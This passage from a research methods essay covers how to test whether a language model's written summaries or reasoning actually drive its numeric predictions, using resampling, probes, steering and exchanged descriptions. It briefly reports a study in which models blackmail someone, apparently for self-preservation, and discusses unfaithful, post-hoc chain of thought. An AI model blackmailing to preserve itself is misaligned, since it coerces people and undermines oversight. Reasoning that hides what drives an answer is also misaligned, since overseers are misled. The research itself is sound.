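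Ratkovic uses "mediator" more loosely. To study whether one remark in a dialogue predicts the next, Ratkovic has a language model write several contexts in which the first remark might appear, then measures how probable the reply is given each context. These contexts link the two remarks statistically, but the speakers never saw them.

Researchers can intervene on a model's own reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds a hint to a question and separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through reasoning that never mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did something similar with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and multiple-choice questions, using hints that presented a wrong answer as a professor's opinion. They found 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each they chose one piece of reasoning that reached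 the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and pasted the first sentence of that reasoning under the question, then the first two, and so on, drawing 100 answers each time. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they pasted more sentences.

The text therefore affected the answer. It is less clear how much of the hint's influence came through the text, because the researchers chose only reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer. Such reasoning would probably favour that answer even if the model had written it without a hint.

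### Resampling within an input

Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a researcher can ask a language model the same question many times and get independent replies. This doesn't work with people, because they remember their earlier answers. In within-input resampling, the researcher gives the model one person's twenty answers many times and records the summary and the number from each run. Repeating this with other people's answers shows whether the pattern is general.

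The method needs no proxy, since X really is constant. Its justification comes from how models generate text, which Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write out as a causal model. At each step, the neural network gives every possible next token a probability, and a sampler uses random noise to pick one. The argument has four premises:

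1. The input is identical in every run, including the instructions, so it can't explain why one run differs from another.
2. The network carries nothing over from one run to the next. Within a run, its probabilities for the next token depend only on the text so far. Its internal states add no outside influence, because it computes them from that text.
3. The sampler's noise is independent at every step. With the input fixed, this noise alone determines which summary the model writes, and new noise then helps to pick the number.
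4. The researcher has recorded all the text between the input and the number.

The randomness in sampling that produced an anxious summary can therefore affect the number only through the words of the summary. If anxious summaries of the same person come with higher numbers, by more than chance would explain, then something in the text raised the numbers. Sampling the summaries is like running a randomised experiment in which the model writes the treatments, so the second part of sequential ignorability, which is hard to defend in studies of people, holds by design.

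The same reasoning limits how much a post-hoc summary could affect the results. A model might compute a prediction of 27 from the answers alone and then write a summary to match, but it would compute 27 in every run. Its prediction could be 27 in one run and 12 in another only if the text it had sampled was different, because nothing else can differ between runs.

### What breaks the argument

Unrecorded reasoning violates the fourth premise. Suppose a model reasons before it writes the summary, and this reasoning includes "this looks like about 30" in one run and "probably 12" in another. The model then writes a gloomy summary and predicts 30 in the first run, but writes a cheerful summary and predicts 12 in the second. The summaries and numbers vary together for the same input, even if the model never uses the summary. Fu and colleagues include such reasoning as a separate variable in their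 causal analysis of reasoning models. In mediation analysis, it is a common cause of the summary and the number. The sensitivity analysis of Imai and colleagues doesn't cover it because the treatment affects it.

If the researcher can see the private reasoning and paste it back, they can fix the problem by treating one reasoning trace as part of the input, holding it fixed along with the answers, and drawing many summaries after it. Otherwise, they can switch the reasoning off or use a model that has none.

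Provider summaries of the reasoning, like those Ma and colleagues received from some of their models, cannot replace the full trace. Such a summary can reflect the number the model was about to predict, so it may correlate with the prediction even when the input is held fixed.

Differences between runs can also be a common cause of the description and the number. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variance in a model's outputs into parts due to the item, the wording of the prompt, and the interactions of these two with each other and with the temperature and model. If half of the runs use a prompt about a person's "difficulties" and half use one about their "personality", the first wording could produce both gloomier summaries and higher numbers. Each wording should count as a separate input, and so should each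 version of the model if the provider updates it between runs.

In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs on the same article give no variation to analyse. Chatterjee notes that this makes a model's label a fixed function of the article, so all the variation is between articles. The temperature setting controls how much the output varies, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature approaches zero. Researchers can raise the temperature for the summary and return it to normal for the number. This changes which summaries the model writes but not how the number depends on a given summary.

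Even with ordinary sampling, a model's answers may vary too little. Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview job applicants. They chose that model because its decisions varied, but found only eight prompts with answers variable enough to use. On those eight, the model answered yes 46% of the time on average.

Resampling can only show the effects of differences between summaries. If the summaries differ a great deal and the number is always 27, those differences evidently don't affect the number. But if every summary of a very anxious person includes the word "anxious", resampling can't show how that word affects the number, even if the effect is large.

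### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance divides the variance of a model's outputs into a part between inputs and a part within them. Wang applies it to benchmark scores, where the two parts come from differences between questions and from a model's varying answers to the same question. The covariance of the summaries and numbers divides in the same way:

Cov(m, Y) = Cov(E[m | X], E[Y | X]) + E[Cov(m, Y | X)]

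The first term on the right measures how the average summary score and average number vary together across people, and the second measures how the score and number vary together for the same person. In case A, the total of 0.64 comes entirely from differences between people. In case B, 0.41 comes from differences between people and 0.23 from variation within the same person. Only the within-person part is evidence that the text affects the number.

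To estimate the correlation within people, the researcher subtracts each person's average from their summary scores and numbers, then correlates what remains. The result can differ in size, and even in sign, from the correlation across people. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, analyze data on age and the volume of part of the brain from 72 people measured twice, about five years apart. The correlation across people was −0.36 at the first measurement and −0.40 at the second, while the correlation within people was −0.70.

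The permutation test must change accordingly. The researcher shuffles each person's numbers among that person's runs instead of moving them as a block. If the text has no effect, every such shuffle is as likely as the real order.

A within-person correlation of zero on one component doesn't rule out an effect of something the component misses. A further split of the variance avoids embeddings altogether. The researcher keeps each summary fixed under its original answers and draws the number several times. If the averages for different summaries of the same person differ by more than the noise in those averages, the choice of summary matters. In the example, the variance of Y divides as follows:

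| Source of variance in Y | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Different summaries of the same person | 0 | 0.15 |
| Different numbers after the same summary | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Repeated draws also make an effect easier to detect. Averaging ten numbers for each summary raises the within-person correlation in case B from 0.45 to about 0.85, while in case A it stays at 0. Because the correlation depends so much on the noise in the draws, it is better to report the slope as well. The slope in case B is 0.64 however many numbers the researcher averages.

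### How many runs per input

With N inputs and k runs for each, Bakdash and Marusich give the within-input correlation N(k − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information the data hold. Standard power calculations then lead to a simple rule. For an 80% chance of detecting a within-input correlation of r at the 5% level, a study needs roughly

N(k − 1) ≥ 8/r²

The earlier example's 200 people with five runs each give 200 × 4 = 800 within-person degrees of freedom, enough to detect a correlation of 0.1. Detecting case B's correlation of 0.45 requires about 40, or ten people with five runs each. Testing twenty components at a significance threshold of 0.25% nearly doubles the number required.

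One run per input is useless for this purpose, and two are inefficient. With 1,000 runs, two runs for each of 500 people leave 500 degrees of freedom for comparing runs within a person, while five runs for each of 200 people leave 800. Using 100 runs for each of ten people would leave 990, but ten people are a poor basis for a claim about people in general. Five to ten runs per input is a sensible choice if the question is about the average effect.

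A claim about a single input (N = 1) needs many more runs, about 90 to detect a correlation of 0.3. Separate results for each input are sometimes worth the extra runs, because the pooled correlation assumes the same slope for every input. If anxious wording raises the number for some people and lowers it for others, the effects can cancel out when pooled.

### What a within-input correlation leaves open

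Resampling can show that something in the text changes the number, but not whether the cause is, for example, anxious wording, length or answer leakage. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) distinguishes an attribute's natural effect from its isolated effect. The natural effect includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the attribute, while the isolated effect is that of the attribute alone, averaged over a chosen distribution of the surrounding text. Within-input resampling estimates something like the natural effect.

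Calculating the size of the indirect effect requires a further assumption. In case B, one unit of X raises the summary score by 0.8, and one unit of the summary score raises the number by 0.64, so the indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51. But resampling measures the 0.64 only from differences between summaries of the same person. The multiplication assumes that each unit of the larger differences between different people's summaries has the same effect on the number.

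An early word may also cause the correlation by affecting both the later wording and the number. If a summary happens to open with "Sadly", that word could make the rest of the summary gloomier and separately raise the number. The later sentences would then correlate with the number across summaries of the same input without affecting it. To check this, the researcher can keep the opening fixed and resample everything after it. If the later wording still predicts the number, the opening can't be the whole explanation.

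Macar and colleagues did this sentence by sentence in the hiring study. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of each résumé and restarted the model once from every sentence. They grouped similar sentences using embeddings and calculated how much the chance of an interview changed, on average, after a sentence from each group. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified made rejection much more likely. Sentences that mentioned skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often lowered the chance of an interview too.

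A model can also restate an idea after the researcher has removed it, which hides the idea's effect. To account for this, Macar and colleagues compared the original runs with runs in which the removed idea never came back. They studied a scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" barely changed what the models did, while removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

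## Checking whether the number is settled before the description is written

Comparing runs on the same answers shows whether differences between summaries change the predicted number, but not what determines the part of the prediction that stays the same. Suppose a model predicts between 25 and 29 for one person, whichever summary it writes. The range may already be fixed once the model has processed the twenty answers, or every summary it writes for this person may lead to a prediction in that range. Researchers can use a hidden-state probe to look for an early prediction in the activations that precede the summary.

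A probe can succeed even if the model hasn't settled on a number yet, because the activations encode the twenty answers and a regression can estimate a likely number from those.

### Fitting a probe along the description

The method requires a model whose activations the researcher can record, which in practice usually means one with public weights. It has four steps:

1. Run the model several times on each person's answers and save the activations at the last token before the summary. That position can draw on the whole input. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, the activations there are 4,096 numbers.
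2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts Y from these activations, cross-validating it as for an embedding probe and choosing the layer, like the penalty, from the fitting parts only.
3. Do the same with the activations after 10% of the summary, 20%, and so on, fitting a new probe each time.
4. Compare held-out R² at the different points.

Before the summary begins, one person's activations are the same in every run, because the network has processed the same text. The best possible probe at that point predicts each person's average number, so its R² can't exceed the share of the variance in Y that lies between people. The researcher needs repeated runs to estimate this ceiling. For the two models in the previous section, one that ignored its summary (case A) and one that used only its summary (case B), the ceilings are:

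| Position of the probe | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the summary | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| After the summary | 0.64 | 0.41 |

A good enough probe could reach the early ceiling in both cases. Even if early prediction is perfect, the model could still take its number entirely from the summary, because the answers determine what kind of summary it will write. Later, R² stays flat in case A but rises in case B, where chance variation in the summary affects the number.

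### What to compare the probe with

A second probe should predict Y from the input text alone. For the questionnaire, this could be a regression on the twenty ratings, plus a more flexible model that allows for combinations of them. If the ratings predict Y with an R² of 0.60 and the activations with 0.62, the activations provide little evidence about what the model has computed.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues made this comparison on maths problems in *Knowing Before Saying* (2025). They trained a small neural network, called a probe, on a model's activations to predict whether the model's answer would be right, starting before the model had written a word. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 76.4% on olympiad problems, while BERT, an older text classifier that was given only the prompt, scored 69.1%. On Chinese school exam problems,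 the scores were 69.1% and 66.2%. The activations held some extra information, but much of the probe's accuracy could be achieved from the wording of the question alone, probably because the wording indicates how hard the question is. A probe can also predict that a model will fail without having any information about which answer the model will give.

A control task tests how much the probe can compute on its own. Hewitt and Liang introduced the idea in 2019, using random labels that a probe could learn only by memorizing them. In the questionnaire example, the researcher could pick two of the statements, assign a random number from 0 to 40 to each of the 25 possible pairs of ratings, and train the probe to predict those numbers for new people. Because the numbers are arbitrary, the language model is unlikely to have computed them. If the probe can still predict them, it can compute a number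 from the ratings itself, so its success with the real predictions is weak evidence that the model had already computed one.

A model may compute something without using it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave Gemma 2 9B a task that requires keeping track of nested brackets. Linear probes recovered the nesting depth from its hidden states with 82% accuracy, yet the model got every problem wrong when it wrote out its full working. To find out whether a decodable quantity affects the output, a researcher has to change that quantity and see whether the output changes.

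### Steering yes/no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, combined a probe with such an intervention. They studied five small models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered yes/no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

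The researchers recorded the activations at that last colon. They averaged the activations that preceded a final answer of "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, w. They scored each new question by how closely its activations pointed along w. They fitted this probe on 500 questions per task and tested it on 500 others. They measured its performance with AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

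| Task | AUC across the five models | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Cox and colleagues note that the probes did worse where written reasoning helped more, as one would expect if the models work out harder answers as they write. The sports task doesn't fit this account well. Reasoning helped there almost as much as in logical deduction, yet the early probes did far better. A sentence that pairs a footballer with a free throw contains strong clues to the answer, and a probe might detect these before the model has combined them into an answer.

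The probes detected more than the correct answer. Gemma 2 9B got about 12% of the anachronism questions wrong, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.999, so it must have predicted most of the mistakes too. Without a text-only baseline, it is hard to know whether the probe detected an early answer or just the surface cues that misled the model.

The steering experiment addresses part of this doubt. For questions that a model had answered correctly, the researchers added a multiple of w to its activations at every token after the prompt to push it toward the wrong answer. For comparison, they also pushed along random directions of the same length, at right angles to w. The abstract of *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version of the study listed at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that steering flipped over half of the answers. The later version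 reports only that it "often" flipped them.

Flipping half of the answers is weak evidence on its own, because a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model until it guesses, and guessing on a balanced yes/no task flips half of its answers. Pushes in random directions did level off at around 50%. The better evidence is that pushes along w flipped more answers than random pushes for every model and task. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where random pushes had less effect.

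When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often had one or both of two faults. In confabulation, the model made up a false premise that supported the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. In non-entailment, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow from them. For example, one model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged it implausible that limes were the cheapest. The two faults usually occurred together. In a random sample of 200 cases, GPT-5-mini labelled the reasoning as confabulation in 47, non-entailment in 40 and both in 108. Reasoning with both faults looks more like general disruption than an attempt to justify an answer.

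The two faults suggest different routes to the answer. In confabulation, steering changes the text, which may then produce the answer. In non-entailment, the answer changes without support from the text, which Cox and colleagues take as evidence of a route that bypasses the reasoning. But they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have pushed it directly toward "yes" or "no". They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. A researcher could go further and paste the steered reasoning into a fresh run without steering, so that any change in the answer would have to come from the text.

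An early answer can also still change. On the anachronism questions, the early probes were almost perfect, yet between 52% and 78% of answers flipped when the reasoning was replaced with an edited version that implied the opposite answer. On social acceptability, between 10% and 38% flipped, although the probes' AUC was just as high.

The study also included one model trained to reason at length, GPT-OSS 20B. In that model, early probes exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models work out most of their answers during the reasoning.

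### Arithmetic that happens during the text

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, found answers that formed later. They used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the models solved almost perfectly by writing out each step. At every token and layer, the researchers used a linear probe to try to recover each variable's value, a digit from 0 to 9.

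Their conclusions changed between versions of the paper. In the first, they reported that models solved one-step parts of a problem before starting to write and did longer calculations in the written working. For the problem above, probes recovered B from Qwen2.5-7B with 99.7% accuracy before the working began. In the latest version, retitled *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, they conclude that models mostly compute even these intermediate values as they write. On one set of two-step problems, probes recovered the intermediate value 47.7% of the time and the final answer 17.2% before the working began. Both figures reached 100% during the working.

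Kudo and colleagues checked this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from a different problem. If the answer changes to that of the other problem, the replaced activations mattered. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching activations at the written working often changed the final answer, while patching those at the problem statement had little effect. The words of the working were held fixed, so patching the problem statement measured something close to its direct effect on the answer.

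An experiment from the first version shows why holding the words fixed matters. When the researchers patched the early activations that encoded B and let the model write freely, its final answer always changed. When they applied the same patch but kept the original working in place, the final answer always agreed with that working. The early value therefore influenced the answer through the text. Similarly, a model could form an early impression of a person's stress, write a summary that reflects it, and then take the number from the summary.

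Several differences between the tasks could explain why the two studies disagree. Kudo and colleagues point out that the questions on which early probes did best need only factual knowledge or common sense, which a model can often apply without writing anything, while their arithmetic problems require computing one result before the next. In the other study, early probes did worst on logical deduction, the task most like theirs. The topic of an arithmetic problem also doesn't indicate its answer, whereas a question that mentions an iPhone at Iwo Jima strongly suggests an anachronism. Finally, a probe for a digit has to distinguish ten possible values instead of the two for a yes/no answer.

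The stress score partly resembles both. It has many possible values, but each of the twenty ratings probably raises or lowers it a little, and a ridge regression can easily add up these contributions. A high early R² is therefore likely no matter how the model gets its number, so the comparison with the ratings matters more here than it would for arithmetic.

### From yes/no answers to numbers

The closest study for numbers is *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026). Piskorz et al. had Llama-2-7B predict the next number in a series, 100 times for each series. They then trained a neural network to predict the average of those 100 predictions from the model's activations at the end of the input. One part of the network predicted the order of magnitude and another the value within it. They split the prediction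 this way because the numbers varied greatly in size, so a score from 0 to 40 doesn't need the split.

For series between −1 and 1, the network's mean squared error was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for simply using the average of the series. It also predicted how much the model's answers would vary. Intervals that were supposed to contain 90% of the predictions contained between 90.5% and 91.3%. This worked less well on unfamiliar data: when the researchers trained the network on artificial series and tested it on real ones, the 90% intervals contained only 67.7% of the predictions.

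The activations before the first digit can contain enough information to predict both a number and its uncertainty. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that much of the model's numerical reasoning happens while it processes the input. Their baselines don't fully establish this, because a neural network trained directly on the raw series might have predicted the model's answers too. The language model also wrote nothing between the series and the number, so the study can't show whether a description would have changed the prediction.

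A probe can even find information that would have improved the model's answer. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) asked open models for statistics about places and companies, such as the unemployment rate in a US county. They also fitted ridge regressions to predict the same statistics from the activations at the last token of the prompt, and tested them on counties in states left out of the fitting. The regressions usually ranked places and companies more accurately than the models' written answers did. For Llama 3 8B and 70B, their rank correlation was 16 percentage points higher on average. The written answers were as good or better for common statistics such as population, but for rarer ones, such as the share of mortgages in arrears, they clustered on a few values.

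These regressions predicted the true statistic rather than the number the model would write. They also learned from labelled examples, which the model didn't have. For US companies, a prompt with only the company's name mostly worked as well as one that asked for a particular figure. The name-only prompt didn't ask for a figure, so its activations are unlikely to have contained the model's answer. More likely, they encoded general facts about the company, which the regression learned to turn into an estimate.

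When a model describes a county before giving a number, a probe must predict the model's number, Y, rather than the actual outcome, because a probe that predicts the outcome may be using information that never affects Y. Writing a description doesn't necessarily bring that information into the answer. Buckmann and colleagues compared a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, with the model it was based on. QwQ-32B wrote a median of 1,767 tokens per answer and the base model wrote 8, but QwQ-32B's estimates were not consistently better, and a regression on the base model's activations beat both models on most variables. A description might therefore account fully for the number and still leave out much of what the model has encoded about the county.

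Steering can be adapted to numbers. The direction could be the average activation before high predictions minus the average before low ones. Kudo and colleagues cite work by Heinzerling and Inui, who found directions for numeric attributes such as birth years and populations and could change them by intervening. For a stress score, the result would be a slope, in points per unit of steering, instead of a flip rate. Random directions and steering both ways are still necessary. A disrupted model might fall back on a typical number such as 20, which would raise low predictions and lower high ones. If the direction represents the score, steering one way should raise both low and high predictions, and steering the other way should lower both.

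### Resampling from partial descriptions

A researcher who can't record activations can cut a description off partway and have the model continue it many times. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, did this with maths problems, drawing 128 continuations from each cut. They define the potential of the text so far as the share of continuations that reach the correct answer.

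For a number with no correct answer, the natural measure is the spread of the predictions. Let Vₜ be the variance of Y over continuations from the first t tokens of the summary, and let μₜ be the average of Y over the same continuations. The law of total variance gives

E[Vₜ₊₁ | first t tokens] = Vₜ − Var(μₜ₊₁ | first t tokens)

On average, each token reduces the variance by exactly the variance of the average prediction across that token's possible values. Suppose the variance for one person is 16 before the summary, 15 after its first sentence, 6 after a sentence about feeling overwhelmed, and 5 at the end. The sentence about feeling overwhelmed then accounts for 9 of the 11 points by which the variance fell. If the sharp drop comes at "stress probably in the high twenties", the cause is answer leakage. In case A, the variance would stay at 0.36 throughout, while in case B it would fall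 on average from 0.74 to 0.59.

A single summary may not follow the average, because a sentence that contradicts the previous one can widen the spread again. The researcher should therefore trace several summaries per person and plot μₜ along with Vₜ. Bachmann and colleagues prove a similar result for potential, which on average never falls along reasoning that ends in the right answer, but individual traces were much more erratic. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, only 42% of the successful traces from Qwen2.5-7B improved steadily. Sharp jumps occurred in 62% and sharp drops in 9.5%. In 14%, the potential stayed near zero until a late spike, often because the model guessed correctly.

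The method takes a lot of compute. If the predictions are roughly normal, 50 continuations are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 10%, so testing one summary at eleven cuts, with 50 continuations each, takes 550 runs. But the method uses the prediction itself, so you don't have to train a probe or decide whether the probe is doing the calculation.

A narrow spread at the start could mean that the number is already settled, or that the model reliably writes a description that leads to it. Models solved the arithmetic problems of Kudo and colleagues almost every time, so continuations from the bare question would nearly all have ended in the same digit. By this measure, the answer was settled before the working began, but the probes could rarely find it at that point. The models reliably wrote the right steps and needed them to get the answer. A stress score that comes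 out at 27 in every run could depend on its summary in the same way. Finding out would require removing the summary or replacing it with one the model would not have written.

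## Withholding and exchanging descriptions

A researcher can test whether a stress score depends on its summary by removing the summary, or replacing it with other text, and running the model again. If the score consistently changes while the person's twenty answers stay the same, the change in text must be the cause.

### Five conditions

| Condition | What the model reads before it gives the number |
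|---|---|
| Input only | The person's answers |
| Description only | The model's summary of that person |
| Both | The answers and the summary |
| Exchange | The answers and a summary of someone else |
| Filler | The answers and meaningless text as long as the summary |

The "both" condition recreates the original run. If the researcher pastes the model's own summary back where the model wrote it, the numbers should have the same distribution as before. A different distribution means the pasting changed something else, such as who appears to have written the text. Liu and colleagues changed the apparent author by introducing the summary as a supplement from a model and telling the reader it could refer to the supplement "as you see fit". A model might give such a note less weight than its own words.

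The researcher should compare the predictions for each person across conditions. Accuracy is a poor substitute because a condition can change most of the predictions without changing accuracy. If two sets of predictions each correlate 0.4 with people's real stress, the correlation between the two sets could be anything from −0.68 to 1. The researcher should also run the "both" condition twice to see how much the predictions differ by chance.

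If the model makes the same predictions from the answers alone as from the answers and the summary together, it doesn't need the summary, though it may still use the summary when there is one. If the predictions differ, the cause could be the summary's content or just the extra tokens, which allow the model to do more computation. Replacing the summary with filler helps to separate these causes. If only the content matters, the predictions with filler should be roughly the same as those from the answers alone.

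If the model makes the same predictions from the summary alone as from the summary and the answers together, the summary is sufficient for those predictions. However, the model may still have ignored the summary in the original run, when it also had the answers.

The exchange condition is the most direct test of whether a different description would have changed the number. If pasting in another person's summary moves the predictions toward those the model usually gives for that person, the model is using the text.

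### What summaries alone can predict

Liu and colleagues ran three of the conditions: input only, description only and both. Their data came from 816 people in China who had rated twenty statements about the Big Five personality traits and completed nine other scales, on subjects such as stress, coping and resilience. Reasoning models predicted each person's answers on the nine scales from the twenty ratings. The researchers then used a model to extract any summary of the person from each reasoning trace. In new runs, five models made the predictions again from these summaries, with or without the ratings.

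The models' predictions reached an R² of 0.91 with the summaries alone. This R² measures how closely the correlations between the Big Five traits and the other scales, such as the correlation between neuroticism and stress, agree between the models' predictions and the human data. A model that gave everyone the stress score typical of their level of neuroticism could match these correlations well and still be far off for many individuals.

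The correlations between predicted and real scores, averaged over the scales, are much lower:

| Model | Summary only | Ratings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.361 | 0.376 | 0.402 |
| GLM | 0.395 | 0.418 | 0.421 |
| Qwen | 0.399 | 0.432 | 0.435 |
| Claude | 0.403 | 0.442 | 0.445 |
| Gemini | 0.345 | 0.374 | 0.389 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.445, corresponds to only about 20% of the variance. Liu and colleagues argue that such correlations can't be high because personality is only loosely related to the other scales. That is a fair defence of the models, but the individual figures are still the ones to use for judging whether a summary contains what the model needs to predict a particular person's score. By that measure the summaries did well, keeping 91% to 96% of the correlation obtained with the ratings.

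A good match on patterns doesn't guarantee useful predictions in other surveys either. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) fitted a regression to survey answers that language models had invented, then used it to predict real people's performance from their attitudes and engagement. Its R² averaged −0.14 across models, with a median of −0.06, while the same regression fitted to human answers reached 0.28. Some of this failure may come from how the models used the rating scales, since a regression that gets every relationship right can still have a negative R² if it predicts too high for everyone. The researchers conclude that the models partly made up the routes by which one variable appears to affect another, and warn against using such data to discover causal pathways.

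### Whether a summary can add information

For all five models in the study by Liu and colleagues, accuracy was highest with both the ratings and the summary, lower with the ratings alone, and lowest with the summary alone. Liu and colleagues take the gain from adding the summary as a sign that the summary contains "emergent, second-order information" about how a person's traits combine. The gain was only 0.003 for three of the models, and 0.015 and 0.026 for the other two.

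A summary that a model wrote from the ratings can't add information about the person. Let Z be the person's real stress score, and let I(Z; X) be the mutual information between Z and the ratings, which measures how much the ratings reduce uncertainty about Z. The model knew nothing else about the person, so

I(Z; X, M) = I(Z; X)

An ideal predictor would therefore gain nothing from the summary, but a real model can, just as writing out the steps helps with a long multiplication even though the question already determines the answer. The summary may bring in the model's general knowledge of psychology, do part of the computation in advance, or draw attention to the ratings that matter most. It might also help simply by repeating the ratings. A researcher could check this by replacing the summary with a plain restatement of the twenty ratings, of about the same length, and seeing whether accuracy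 rises as much.

Some of the summaries may also have contained part of the answer. The models had the target scale in their input when they wrote their reasoning, and one of the nine scales measured risk perception. The sample summary in Liu and colleagues' paper describes "the risk perception of an individual who is sensitive, prone to worry", and adds that this person often overestimates the chance of bad events. That is close to a prediction about the target scale. A fairer test of sufficiency would show the model the target scale only after it had written the summary.

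Liu and colleagues call the summary "instrumental in shaping the final prediction", though they also describe their analyses as primarily observational. Their conditions show that a new run can use a summary well. But they never paired a person's ratings with a summary that didn't match them, so they can't show how much the original predictions depended on the summary.

### Exchanging descriptions at random

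Duan, Ba and colleagues (2026) ran an exchange test in *Biological Reasoning-Informed Regression for Interpretable Regulatory DNA Activity Prediction*. Their system, R3LM, predicts how strongly a 200-letter stretch of DNA boosts gene activity. Its input is a card with the DNA sequence and some of the sequence's features, such as where particular proteins are likely to bind. One language model reads the card and writes a seven-step rationale that ends with an activity level from 0 to 3. A second model receives the card and the rationale, without the final line that gives the level, and predicts the activity as a continuous number. The test therefore shows how the second model uses text that another model wrote.

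The researchers kept each card in place and reassigned the rationales at random. For K562, a type of human cell, the correlation between predicted and measured activity fell from 0.8246 to 0.0198. A separately trained model that predicted from the card alone reached 0.6886. If R3LM's second model had only lost the benefit of a good rationale, its correlation might have fallen to about that level. Its fall to almost zero, even with the correct card, is strong evidence that the predictions depend on the rationales.

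A simple model gives an idea of how strong the dependence is. Suppose each prediction is a weighted mixture of the number that the card implies (weight a) and the number that the rationale implies (weight b), with a + b = 1, and the two numbers are the same when card and rationale match. If r is the original correlation with measured activity, then after a random exchange the correlation should be

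r · a / √(a² + b²)

Equal weights would leave a correlation of 0.58. The observed 0.0198 implies that the card had a weight of only about 2%. But the test set had 100 sequences, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.18 to 0.22, and the card's weight could be as high as 21%.

This assumes that the second model followed the wrong rationale. The mismatch might instead have disrupted the model so much that its predictions were close to random, which would also bring the correlation near zero. The researcher can distinguish these cases by comparing the predictions with the activity of the donor sequences. That correlation should be close to the original 0.82 if the model followed the text, and near zero if it was merely disrupted. Duan and colleagues report only the correlation for the sequences on the cards.

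The test also can't show which part of the rationale matters. The system deletes the concluding line, but in the paper's example the seventh reasoning step also mentions "Level 2", so answer leakage could explain some of the drop. Leakage probably doesn't explain all of it, because the first model got the level exactly right for only 42% of K562 sequences in the training data, which seems too few to support a correlation of 0.82.

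### The baseline and the mismatch

The model trained on cards alone shows what is possible without rationales, but not what R3LM's second model would do without them, because training on rationales changes a model in other ways. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, with and without written rationales before the answers. With rationales, accuracy was more than 40 points higher on all four sets of maths problems but lower on 11 of the 18 datasets. A difference between two separately trained models therefore combines the effect of having the text with the effect of training on it.

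This problem doesn't arise in the questionnaire example, where the same model can run in all five conditions. For a system like R3LM, the researcher could give the second model some training examples without rationales, so that it can handle both cases, and then withhold the rationale at test time.

The exchanged pairs are hard to interpret for a different reason. In training, every rationale described the card that came with it and usually mentioned most of the binding sites on that card. The second model could therefore get all the information it needed from the rationale, and nothing in training taught it what to do when the rationale and the card disagreed. Such conflicts never occur in normal use, so a model's response to a random exchange may be a poor guide to how it handles matching pairs.

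Random exchange also gives an ordinary language model a summary that it is unlikely to have written for the person being predicted. If the answers show a calm, sociable person and the summary describes an anxious recluse, the model may disregard the summary because it contradicts the answers, even though it would have relied on a summary that fitted. It could also treat the summary as newer or better information and give it more weight. Random exchange can therefore understate or overstate the effect of the text.

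### Exchanges between similar cases

The obvious remedy is to choose donors whose answers differ only slightly from the recipient's. For the questionnaire, these could be people whose twenty ratings differ from the recipient's by no more than three points in total. Their summaries will usually be believable descriptions of the recipient too.

Let pᵢ be the model's average prediction for person i with that person's own summary, and let pⱼ be the same average for the donor. The researcher can then fit

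Y(xᵢ, Mⱼ) = c + a·pᵢ + b·pⱼ

If the predictions follow the answers, a is 1 and b is 0. If they follow the summary, a is 0 and b is 1. Suppose the model usually predicts 18 for Ann and 24 for Ben, but predicts 22 when given Ann's answers with Ben's summary. This is four of the six points from Ann's usual prediction to Ben's, so b is about 0.67 for this pair. Ben's answers with Ann's summary should then give about 20.

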